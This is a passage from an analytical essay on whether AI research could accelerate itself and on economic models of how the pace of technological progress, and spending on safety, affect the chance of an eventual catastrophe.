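| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

Ho and Whitfill instead fitted the idea production function to three subfields of AI research, counting the authors publishing in each subfield as its workforce. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent credible intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last is entirely above 1.

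Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to calculate how quickly software would improve after full automation. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and −0.01 for φ, so each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

That λ deserves some suspicion, since economists usually expect a value of 1 or less. A likely explanation is that compute grew rapidly over the same years and the fit credits the researchers with some of what the chips did. Chan and colleagues name this as a source of upward bias, because some software improvements pay off only at large scale. With λ at 1 and φ unchanged, r would be 0.99. (A fit restricted in that way would probably choose a different φ too, so this shows how sensitive the result is and isn't a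 better estimate.)

Other errors bias the results in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat making AI researchers more capable as equivalent to just adding more of them. The evidence makes it plausible that r is above 1 but does not establish it.

The feedback loops through chip design and revenue could help if software alone were not enough, but they are slower. A company can start using a better model almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

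In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. Those figures now look low, given that the pace at Anthropic was already near double in October 2026.

### Can researchers replace chips?

All of these estimates of r assume that more research labour is useful even when the number of chips stays the same. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this by estimating σ between research compute and labour. If σ is above 1, software progress can explode on fixed compute when λ + φ exceeds 1, but if σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then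 have been enough to cause an explosion.

The data cover wages, headcounts and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. A company that minimises its costs uses more of whichever input becomes cheaper. So σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, can be estimated from how much compute per researcher rises when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means labour is a good substitute for compute.

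Another version of the estimate assumes that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models, rather than a certain amount of compute. Each experiment then needs more chips as those models grow. This version puts σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

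The same history can support both answers, as a made-up example shows. Suppose compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, the largest models need 100 times as much compute as before, and companies give each researcher 100 times as much. If we measure in compute, the price fell tenfold and use per researcher rose a hundredfold, so σ is 2. If we measure in large experiments, the price rose tenfold, since each one needs 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price. Each researcher still runs as many experiments as before, so σ is 0.

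The data are weak and don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, at every company and in every year. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 percent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, though the two sources may define these categories differently. The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 and crossing the threshold when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices.

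How much a fixed stock of chips limits automated research depends in practice on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. AI developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. If some improvements show up only at full scale, a shortage of chips will hold back even a huge automated workforce.

### A lasting acceleration or a single step

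A doubling of the pace of AI progress could be a one-time gain or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Progress has sped up before for reasons that had little to do with automated research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

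Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI's help could produce a temporary "growth spurt". If training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double, even if the improved process eventually needs no compute. The same limit applies to a process that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency. AI may also make the easiest improvements first, as *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes. When the researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents tune a small training program, they found real improvements, but mostly small adjustments to existing settings.

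The pace of progress over the next year or two should help to tell these possibilities apart. If research effort rises only once, progress should jump and then slow down again, as in Jones's model. If AI's help grows steadily, progress could stay at about twice its old pace. If faster research produces AI that speeds up research further, the pace will keep rising even if compute and staff grow no faster. Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump followed by steady progress, but Mowshowitz argues that its unreleased models no longer fit that pattern. METR also found that AI's contribution was growing over time. Both points suggest more than a one-time jump, although a few models over a few months can't establish a trend.

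A more direct test is how much each gain in capability adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. They spread the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff had reported by April 2026 over the 16 points gained since February 2025, which gives 9 percent per point. Even 9 percent is generous, because the calculation treats a gain in staff productivity as a gain in all research effort.

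The later polls suggest a steeper rise. If self-reported productivity really doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and the two models are less than about five points apart, the same generous method would put Anthropic over the threshold. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the models would have to be less than two points apart.

Better data could replace these polls. Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, but they found no public figures for the last of these. OpenAI has disclosed that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026, but it has not disclosed how large the share had become.

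## If all technology speeds up equally, does total risk fall?

Suppose the acceleration at AI companies spread evenly to every field, so that vaccines, weapons, chips and safety methods all arrived sooner in the same proportion. New technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves, so one might expect faster progress to make a catastrophe more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a sector-neutral acceleration usually makes an eventual catastrophe less likely, or leaves its probability unchanged. They start from a bare model in which nobody reacts to danger by spending more on safety. (Adding such reactions mostly strengthens the result.)

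### Less time at each dangerous level

If all risk is state risk, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. As long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level once, so one can add up the cumulative hazard level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The integral on the right multiplies the hazard rate at each level by the time the world spends at that level. Doubling the pace of progress halves that time and therefore halves X, even though each technology is as dangerous as before.

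In the made-up example below, the hazard rate rises and then falls over five doublings of technology, and is negligible after that.

| Doubling of technology | Hazard rate per year | X if each doubling takes 40 years | X if each takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.3% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.5% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 0.2% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Fifth | 0.05% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
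| Total X | | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Chance of catastrophe | | 37% | 21% |

People living on the faster path would have good reason to think it was the more dangerous one. By year 60 their cumulative hazard is 0.18, against 0.10 on the slower path, and the slower path's total does not overtake theirs until about year 93. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in their slides that, under pure state risk, concern for the short term rather than the long term can justify slowing technology down, which reverses the usual positions in this debate.

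The argument holds only if the acceleration leaves a lasting lead. If progress from each later level is as fast as it would have been anyway, even a brief burst removes some dangerous years and brings everything afterwards forward. But in Jones's growth model, technology that has run ahead of research effort slows down until effort catches up, so a temporary burst of AI research would gradually lose its lead. Suppose the burst halves the length of the first two doublings in the table, saving 40 years, and the third doubling then takes 80 years instead of 40. The world spends those 40 extra years at its most dangerous level, so X rises from 0.46 to 0.58 and the chance of catastrophe rises from 37 to 44 percent. If the slowdown came during the fifth doubling instead, X would fall to 0.40. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accordingly list the effect of a temporary lead as ambiguous.

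### When the danger never ends

In the table, the danger eventually passes. If the hazard rate instead settles at 0.1 percent a year and stays there, the hazard summed over all future years is infinite, and catastrophe is eventually certain. A temporary acceleration subtracts only a finite amount from that sum, so catastrophe remains certain.

The finite and infinite cases together make a simple argument for speed. If X is finite, a temporary acceleration lowers it, and if X is infinite, the acceleration doesn't affect whether a catastrophe eventually happens. So even without knowing which case holds, we can conclude that speeding everything up doesn't raise the probability of an eventual catastrophe.

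Faster progress can still affect when a catastrophe is likely to happen. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1,000 years, and at 1 percent it is 100 years. If faster progress brings the world sooner to a level of technology where the hazard rate stays at 1 percent, civilisation's expected lifetime is shorter.

Unlike a temporary acceleration, a permanent one can make an infinite X finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a year divided by A, with A starting at 1, so that better technology always means more safety. If A rises by 0.02 every year, the hazard rate falls too slowly to make X finite. The chance of survival is 22 percent over 1,000 years and about 2 percent over 100,000 years, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If A instead grows by 2 percent a year, compounding, X is 0.5 and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is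 61 percent. At 4 percent a year, that chance is 78 percent.

Whether ideas are getting harder to find therefore matters for survival as well as income. If the research workforce stays the same size and φ is below 1, technology grows roughly as time raised to the power 1/(1−φ). Under the hazard function just described, X is then finite only if φ is above zero. Trammell and Korinek estimate that φ is −2. At that value, a world whose research effort stopped growing would eventually suffer the catastrophe, even though its technology would keep improving forever. A different hazard function would give a different threshold for φ.

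Stagnation is the extreme case, because it holds the hazard rate constant forever and so makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of early biotechnology again. After enough repetitions, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

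But "eventually" can mean a very long time. If the present hazard rate were one in 100,000 a year, a 1,000-year halt would carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, which many people would accept to avoid something worse. Catastrophe under stagnation is certain only over an unlimited future, so we can infer little from that result about the next few centuries.

A more serious weakness is that this bare model doesn't explain why the hazard rate should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that if technology has so far made the world more dangerous, following the model means accelerating in the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers have mostly asserted, with little defence, that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils". Their own defence of that claim depends on richer societies buying more safety.

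### When the steps themselves are dangerous

All of this concerns the danger of having a technology. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) has a metaphor that fits the danger of inventing one. Inventing is like drawing balls from a giant urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy. Nuclear weapons, for example, need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any student with the right idea could have destroyed a city.

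On the simplest reading of the urn, drawing faster makes no difference to the total risk, because it doesn't change how many black balls lie among the next hundred. But one can also imagine that balls are more dangerous when people draw several at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover the range of possibilities with one equation:

δ = k · A^α · (dA/dt)^ζ

Here k sets the scale, and α describes whether later steps are more dangerous than earlier ones. The exponent ζ describes how the hazard rate responds to the pace of progress. Adding up over levels of technology, as before, gives

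X = ∫ k · A^α · (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the pace multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time for which it applies, so X changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Acceleration lowers X when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. At ζ = 0 the equation describes pure state risk.

Suppose a set of technologies will arrive over 20 years, and the hazard rate during that time is 1 percent a year. Then X is 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. The table shows how that chance changes if the same technologies arrive sooner.

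| ζ | Twice as fast (10 years) | Ten times as fast (2 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 6% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 47% |
| 2 | 33% | 86% |

The range runs from 10 to 33 percent if speed doubles, and from 2 to 86 percent if it increases tenfold. The value of ζ therefore matters far more if AI research sets off an explosion than if it only doubles the pace.

Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model and 2024 model of AI risk both have ζ = 1. In the 2016 model, each proportional advance in technology carries another chance of catastrophe. Society can choose to stop at some level of technology in both models, but how fast it gets there doesn't affect the odds of catastrophe.

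ζ is large if each step becomes much more dangerous when steps come faster. If doubling the pace makes each step 41 percent more dangerous, ζ is 1.5, and if it makes each step twice as dangerous, ζ is 2. For example, a team of inspectors might have ten weeks to check each new AI system when five arrive a year, but only five weeks when ten arrive. If halving the time doubles the chance of missing a fatal flaw, the hazard rate quadruples, because twice as many systems arrive and each is twice as dangerous. A faster pace also makes each step more dangerous if people have less time to learn from one near miss before the next experiment begins, or if a health service could contain one escaped pathogen but not two. New technologies can also interact, so that two are dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone.

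Most of these examples require something that does not speed up with everything else. If the inspectors' tools also became twice as good, inspectors would check each system as thoroughly as before, and ζ would fall back to 1. A ζ well above 1 is therefore often a sign that some safeguard depends on human attention, institutional speed or biological growth, and that the acceleration is less neutral than it looks.

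ζ could also be below 1. For example, two rival powers might go on alert whenever a new kind of weapon appears. If two such weapons appear in the same month, the world may go through one crisis instead of two.

### How much of the risk is transition risk?

A mixture of state risk and transition risk with ζ = 1 also behaves like a ζ somewhere between 0 and 1, since speed reduces the state risk but doesn't change the transition risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses such a mixture to model the takeoff period, the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. At full speed, its scenario has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or an X of about 1.39, half of it state risk. Suppose that capabilities and safety knowledge both arrived twice as fast, as a sector-neutral acceleration implies.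 The state half would shrink to 0.35, the transition half would stay at 0.69, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 65 percent. At half the original speed, it would rise to 88 percent.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not a guide to policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) starts from the same 75 percent, which is a judgement, not a measurement, and comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In both papers, safety knowledge can also grow while capability development is on hold, so slowing down may provide protection. This cannot happen under a sector-neutral change of pace, which by definition affects safety and capability equally.

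The EA Forum's entry on the subject argues that most of the total risk should be transition risk, because natural dangers tend to be state risks, human-made dangers tend to be transition risks, and human-made dangers make up most of the total. This inference is loose because human-made dangers can also be state risks. Nuclear arsenals, for example, endanger people every year that they exist.

Bostrom's urn model also leaves the question unresolved. In it, one invention can create a vulnerability and another can remove it. If bombs were easy to make, the danger would begin with the discovery and last until people found an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. The danger in between is a state risk, like the gap between pathogen and vaccine earlier, so speeding up all technology equally would reduce it. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable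 for good. Only an invention that destroys civilisation more or less at once fits the roulette model. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

### Slowing down and stopping

Under pure transition risk, a permanent halt is the safest path, because the hazard rate is zero when nobody takes a new step. But when ζ is below 1, slowing down without stopping increases total risk. In the 20-year example with ζ = 0.5, slowing progress to a hundredth of its pace reduces the hazard rate only to a tenth of what it was, 0.1 percent a year, and the transition now lasts 2,000 years. X rises from 0.2 to 2, and the chance of catastrophe from 18 to 86 percent. The chance keeps rising as progress slows further, but is zero if progress stops completely.

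This is because a slower world still takes every step eventually, whereas a halted world never takes the later ones. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, a halt cuts off the upper end of the integral, while a slowdown only changes the risk at each level on the way. Over a fixed period, the two look alike. In the example, the slowed world's risk during the first 20 years is only 2 percent. Someone who cares only about those 20 years can therefore reasonably favour a slowdown that is much worse over the whole path.

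A pause is different again, because progress resumes. Gan points out that a pause in frontier AI development removes transition risk for as long as it lasts, while the systems already in use continue to add state risk. Unless someone uses the time to make the next steps safer, the pause adds state risk and postpones the transition risk without reducing it.

### The safest speed

If ζ is above 1, faster growth lowers cumulative state risk but raises cumulative transition risk, so the growth rate that minimises total risk should lie somewhere in between. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain in their December 2025 paper, in a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary, that this rate can be finite but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. They write in the abstract that it "may easily be high". Below this rate, faster growth both raises consumption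 and lowers cumulative hazard, so society faces no trade-off in speeding up.

A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Let S be the state risk and T the transition risk that the world would run at its present pace, and let progress speed up by a factor v at every level of technology. Then

X = S/v + T · v^(ζ−1)

and for ζ above 1, X is smallest at

v = ( S / ((ζ−1)·T) )^(1/ζ)

Suppose X is 0.2 at the present pace. With ζ = 2, the safest pace is twice the present one if four fifths of X is state risk, and half the present one if four fifths is transition risk (the danger from new steps). In both cases, moving to the safest pace lowers X to 0.16. With ζ = 1.2, the safest pace is about 12 times the present one in the first case and 1.2 times in the second. So if ζ is only a little above 1, some acceleration reduces risk even when most of it is transition risk.

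Speeding up too much can also raise total risk. With ζ = 2 and mostly state risk, doubling the pace is ideal, but a tenfold speed-up raises X to about 0.42, more than twice its present value. The safest pace can also be very slow, even if it is above zero. If state risk were only a ten-thousandth of transition risk, the safest pace at ζ = 2 would be a hundredth of the present pace. Whether the world is now above or below its safest speed depends on S, T and ζ, and nobody has measured any of them.

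### Reaching the end sooner

X covers only whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord argues that timing alone can turn progress from a benefit into a loss. Suppose a burst of progress in every field, including moral and political ones, left humanity permanently one year ahead. People would reach each later improvement in the quality of life a year sooner. This would be a pure gain if humanity lasted forever, but humanity will end at some point, and the effect of the burst depends on what determines when.

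If an outside event, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, fixes the date of humanity's end, advancing progress by a year replaces one year at today's quality of life with one at the quality of humanity's final years, which could be far higher. If progress itself brings the end, for example through an invention that leads to extinction soon after its discovery, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity lives through the same history minus one year at today's quality. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album where every track is better than the last. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

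If life in the final years is ten times as good as now, a one-year advance is worthwhile when the chance that an outside cause sets the date is above 10 percent. If life is only twice as good by then, the chance must be above 50 percent.

This is consistent with Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who ask about the probability of a catastrophe and not its date. In the roulette model, acceleration leaves the odds unchanged but brings the fatal step forward, so humanity loses the years in between. Under state risk, skipping a year also avoids that year's danger. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and humanity will end in any case when technology reaches some distant level. By skipping a year, humanity then loses one year of life at today's quality but avoids a 0.1 percent chance of losing everything that follows. This is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 years like the present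 one. At a hazard rate of 0.01 percent, the threshold is 10,000 such years.

Forethought's text acknowledges that progress might lengthen humanity's future by protecting against natural threats. Ord doubts that this is enough to justify general progress, because the natural risk of extinction is small and progress seems to have introduced larger risks. Progress has made most people's lives better so far, but that is no evidence about whether it will also bring humanity's end sooner. Ord does not conclude that progress is bad or that standing still would be better, since a society could be worse off if it stopped advancing, even if continued progress would eventually destroy it.

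## Does a richer society buy enough safety?

The case for speed depends on the hazard rate eventually falling, but nothing in the bare model makes it fall. Economists' main explanation of why it might is that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up a larger share of their income for safety.

### Why survival becomes worth more

Economists often describe the benefit people get from consumption, C, with the utility function

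u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ)

Consumption C is measured in units such that life at C = 1 is no better than death. The curvature γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. An extra unit is worth C^(−γ), so if γ is 1.5, quadrupling consumption cuts the value of one more unit to an eighth.

A year of life is worth all the utility a person gets from living it. At γ = 1.5, a person with consumption C = 9 values a year of life at four years' consumption, or 36. A person with C = 36 values it at ten years' consumption, or 360. The value of a year of life therefore rises tenfold when consumption quadruples.

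Health care seems to follow this pattern. In NBER's *Research Summary* (2013), Jones reports that health spending is rising as a share of national income in every OECD country with data, and suggests that strong diminishing returns to other consumption are part of the reason.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite evidence that γ is above 1 and use 1.5 in their simulation. But a single fixed γ may be a poor guide to a century of growth. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) inferred American living standards from the value people place on small reductions in their risk of death. They estimate that lifetime utility has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while a utility function of fixed shape gives roughly a doubling. Their estimate is sensitive to the interest rate, however, and with a rate four percentage points higher, utility would have fallen by more than half.

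### Researchers who save lives

*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) builds this wealth effect into a growth model. Researchers can look for ideas that raise consumption or for ideas that save lives, such as vaccines and safer roads. If γ is high enough, the value of life rises faster than consumption, and the best policy keeps moving researchers towards saving lives. Consumption then grows much more slowly than it could.

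This doesn't make growth harmful. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out, growth in Jones's main model merely competes with safety for researchers. In the "Russian roulette" version, society does best to stop at some level of technology. If the hazard is k for each proportional advance, that level is

A = ( (k+γ−1)/k )^(1/(γ−1))

Suppose each doubling of technology carries a 0.7 percent chance of catastrophe, which makes k about 0.01. Society then stops advancing technology when A reaches about 2,600 if γ is 1.5, but at about 14 if γ is 3. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the present level is about 9. Society stops earlier when γ is higher because people gain less from further consumption, so they have less reason to keep taking the risk.

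### Can safety keep up with the size of the economy?

In a 2019 paper, written before the work with Trammell, Aschenbrenner made consumption itself a source of danger:

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

Here δ̄ is a constant, C is the world's total consumption and H is its total output of safety goods, such as laboratory protection. Aschenbrenner uses totals because the chance that an engineered pathogen escapes depends on the total amount of hazardous biotechnology rather than the amount per person. Workers produce either consumption goods or safety goods. Scientists add to either consumption technology, A, or safety knowledge, Z, and both kinds of research follow Jones's idea production function.

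If the economy doubles and the split between consumption and safety stays the same, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). Aschenbrenner calls ε − β the scale effect. When it is negative, growth makes the world safer even if nobody becomes more concerned about safety. When it is positive, the hazard rate rises without limit under a fixed split, so survival requires people to keep shifting resources from consumption to safety. They do this fast enough to give civilisation a chance of surviving if γ is above 1, but if γ is 1 or below, they do it too slowly and catastrophe is eventually certain.

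If the scale effect is large enough, no policy can prevent catastrophe. Suppose population grows at rate n and nearly everyone works on safety. Population growth raises the hazard rate by (ε−β)n a year, and better safety technology lowers it by at most β·κ·n, where κ is the returns to research, r, times the effect of ideas on output. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range for κ of 0.5 to 2. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, safety research can lower the hazard rate overall for any κ in that range. With β = 0.25, it can't if κ is 0.5. So if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, catastrophe becomes unavoidable, because safety research has the same diminishing returns as other research.

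Aschenbrenner thinks the scale effect is probably positive, since both technological risk and the share of output spent on safety seem to have risen over the past century. Neither trend is based on good data, and Aschenbrenner found no usable series for safety spending. He also considered the largest scale effects a real possibility.

In a simulation with ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for centuries and then falls. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is 19.3 percent. Thirty years of population growth at 2 percent instead of 1 percent raises that chance to 20.8 percent, because people get rich and turn to safety sooner. A boom followed by an equal slump lowers it by 0.17 percentage points, because it adds danger without making anyone permanently richer. Even hundreds of years after the thirty years of faster growth, observers would have seen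 only higher risk, so the prediction that it improves survival is almost impossible to test.

### Why risk rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model has no researchers and only one choice. Technology grows at 2 percent a year in their simulation, and a planner, an imagined decision-maker acting for everyone, chooses the share x of potential consumption that people actually consume:

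C = A·x

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

The rest, 1 − x, goes to safety, either as spending or as consumption that people give up because of bans on risky technologies. Better technology raises the hazard rate by itself, since α is positive. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so the hazard rate would fall in a society that kept consumption constant and put all further gains into safety. If β were smaller than α, avoiding catastrophe would require consumption to shrink towards zero.

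When should the planner start giving up consumption? Let V be the value of civilisation's future, measured in years of current consumption. Giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard rate by about β percent, so the sacrifice is worthwhile when

β · δ · V > 1

In the simulation, β is 2, the hazard rate δ is 0.1 percent a year today, and V is a little over 200 years. Their product is about 0.4, so the planner spends nothing on safety yet, and the hazard rate rises by 2 percent a year along with technology. As δ and V grow, the product reaches 1 in about 25 years. From then on, the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some find in pollution as countries get richer.

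Whether the fall is fast enough depends on γ. Once the planner has started spending, the best policy keeps

δ = C^(1−γ) / (β·v)

where v is the value of the future in units of utility. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so v levels off and the hazard rate falls in proportion to C^(−(γ−1)). Consumption still grows exponentially, so the hazard rate falls exponentially and the cumulative hazard X is finite. If γ equals 1, v keeps growing and the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, which makes X infinite. If γ is below 1, the future becomes more valuable at the same rate as extra consumption does, and the hazard rate settles at a constant above zero. Long-run survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1.

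Even with γ = 1.5, the hazard rate falls slowly. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, taking more than 170 years to halve, while consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year instead of 2 percent. The chance of surviving from the present on is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, entirely because it skips ten years of hazard rates between 0.10 and 0.12 percent.

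Survival also requires growth to stay fast. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, then k would have to exceed 5 in this simulation. With a research workforce of constant size, that happens only if φ is above 0.8, far above Trammell and Korinek's value of −2.

Safety spending starts suddenly in the model only because of the form of the equation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also tried a version in which the first spending on safety is extremely effective. Spending and risk then rise together for a while, as they seem to have done over the past century, before risk falls. In another version, society adds safeguards that fail independently of one another, and the hazard rate eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent. The rise and fall in risk therefore doesn't depend on one exact formula, though all of these versions have a planner who responds optimally to danger.

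### When faster progress prompts more caution

For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the planner's choice, x, to the equation they use without policy:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · (dA/dt)^ζ · x^β

If the planner already spends on safety, acceleration raises total risk only when ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ−1), rather than 1. This threshold is 5 for β = 2 and γ = 1.5. It is higher because the planner responds to the higher hazard rate by giving up more consumption for safety. Suppose ζ is 2 and the pace of progress doubles. Without a response, the hazard rate quadruples but lasts half as long, so the risk from a given set of technologies doubles. With the best response, the hazard rate rises by only about a third, and the risk from those technologies falls by about a third.

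This result covers only brief accelerations, because a longer one also raises or lowers the value of the future. It also applies only once the planner has started spending on safety. Until then the threshold is still 1, and in the paper's simulation that spending starts about 25 years from now.

The equation also understates how much consumption society must give up to handle several dangers at once, because it assumes that one sacrifice reduces the risk from every experiment under way. This holds for monitoring sewage for new pathogens, since one system can detect a leak from any laboratory, but not for protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge the problem and conclude only that policy can widen the conditions under which acceleration lowers transition risk.

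### Does giving up consumption reduce the danger?

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that a high estimate of present risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If every later century is as dangerous as this one, getting through this one gains little. A hazard rate that falls as people get richer would counter this argument, but Thorstad rejects Aschenbrenner's version of this reply. The objection, as Harris (2023) recounts it in *Summary*, is that technology, not consumption, drives the most worrying risks. For example, a recipe for a pathogen is dangerous however much the people who have it consume.

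This is a strong objection to the 2019 model, in which A raises the hazard rate only by raising C. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their later model survives it, and on the source of danger it does, because A raises the hazard rate directly. But the reply leaves open whether spending can remove the danger. The planner can still make the world safer only by giving up consumption, and the argument still needs β to be larger than α. If some technology became so easy to misuse that no affordable amount of monitoring or restriction could contain it, β would be too small and wealth would not help.

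We also have little reason to expect α and β to stay constant. Safety measures may be weak against today's technologies and strong against later ones, or the reverse. People might also switch to safer products without consuming less, which the single variable x cannot represent. Historical data could at best show how risk has responded to spending so far, but the survival result depends on how risk will respond centuries from now, when most potential consumption goes to safety. Richer people plausibly want to give up more for survival, but the predictions built on this wealth effect are less robust, because the effect alone doesn't determine whether X will be finite.

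### How far actual spending falls short

The planner in these models acts for the whole world. A real government pays the full cost of its safety measures and gets only part of the benefit, since much of the protection goes to other countries and later generations. A planner acting for everyone would presumably not have built opposing nuclear arsenals. Aschenbrenner concedes that real spending is unlikely to be optimal, and treats the optimum as the most that well-designed institutions could achieve with an impatient public.

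Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even at conventional discount rates. They estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade, which they put at 1.85 percent, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this spending would cost about 0.06 percent of the world's consumption and reduce the hazard by more than 5 percent. This implies that β is about 87. They had set it to 2 in their simulation to make the illustration clear.

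With β at 87 and the simulation's other values, β·δ·V is about 17. The planner should already be giving up about 3 percent of consumption, or more than $2 trillion a year. For comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that figure is far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that reduces risk but has another main purpose. The $2 trillion is also rough, since it is extrapolated from an estimate for a programme about a fiftieth of the size, and returns could fall much faster than the equation implies. But even a fiftieth of the $2 trillion would be about 400 times Ord's figure.

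*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that even a small chance of catastrophe from AI justifies substantial investment in safety research, and that current efforts are insufficient.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology can lower total state risk only if policy fails badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. The spending figures suggest that policy is failing badly now, but they can't show how long the failure will last. Their model also doesn't support faster progress without regulation, because much of the benefit of growth in the model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

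Targeted spending also compares well with general growth. In their simulation, getting ten years of technological progress at once raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's programme would add at least a seventh of that and cost less than a thousandth of the decade's consumption. The two figures rest on different assumptions about present risk, but the difference in cost is very large.

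### Can wealth buy safety within months?

The simulated hazard rate rises and falls over centuries, but an AI acceleration might last months, and research could speed up long before most people become richer. Jones and Tonetti's projection from historical data puts incomes only slightly above the old trend in 2060. Even if AI transformed AI research well before then, voters who had not yet gained from it would have no more reason than before to give up consumption for safety.

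Expecting to be rich could give a society more reason to pay for safety today, because it would have a more valuable future to protect. But this effect has a limit when γ is above 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, even the promise of unlimited consumption from tomorrow would raise β·δ·V only from about 0.4 to 0.6, and the planner would still spend nothing on safety.

Suppose instead that technology leaps ahead and potential consumption rises with it at once. The planner in the model adjusts policy immediately, which no government does. The table gives rough results from applying the simulation's equations to leaps much larger than the ten-year one. The last column shows how long policy can be delayed before the leap raises total risk instead of lowering it.

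| Rise in technology | Hazard rate per year with no new safety policy | Potential consumption the planner would give up | Delay that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
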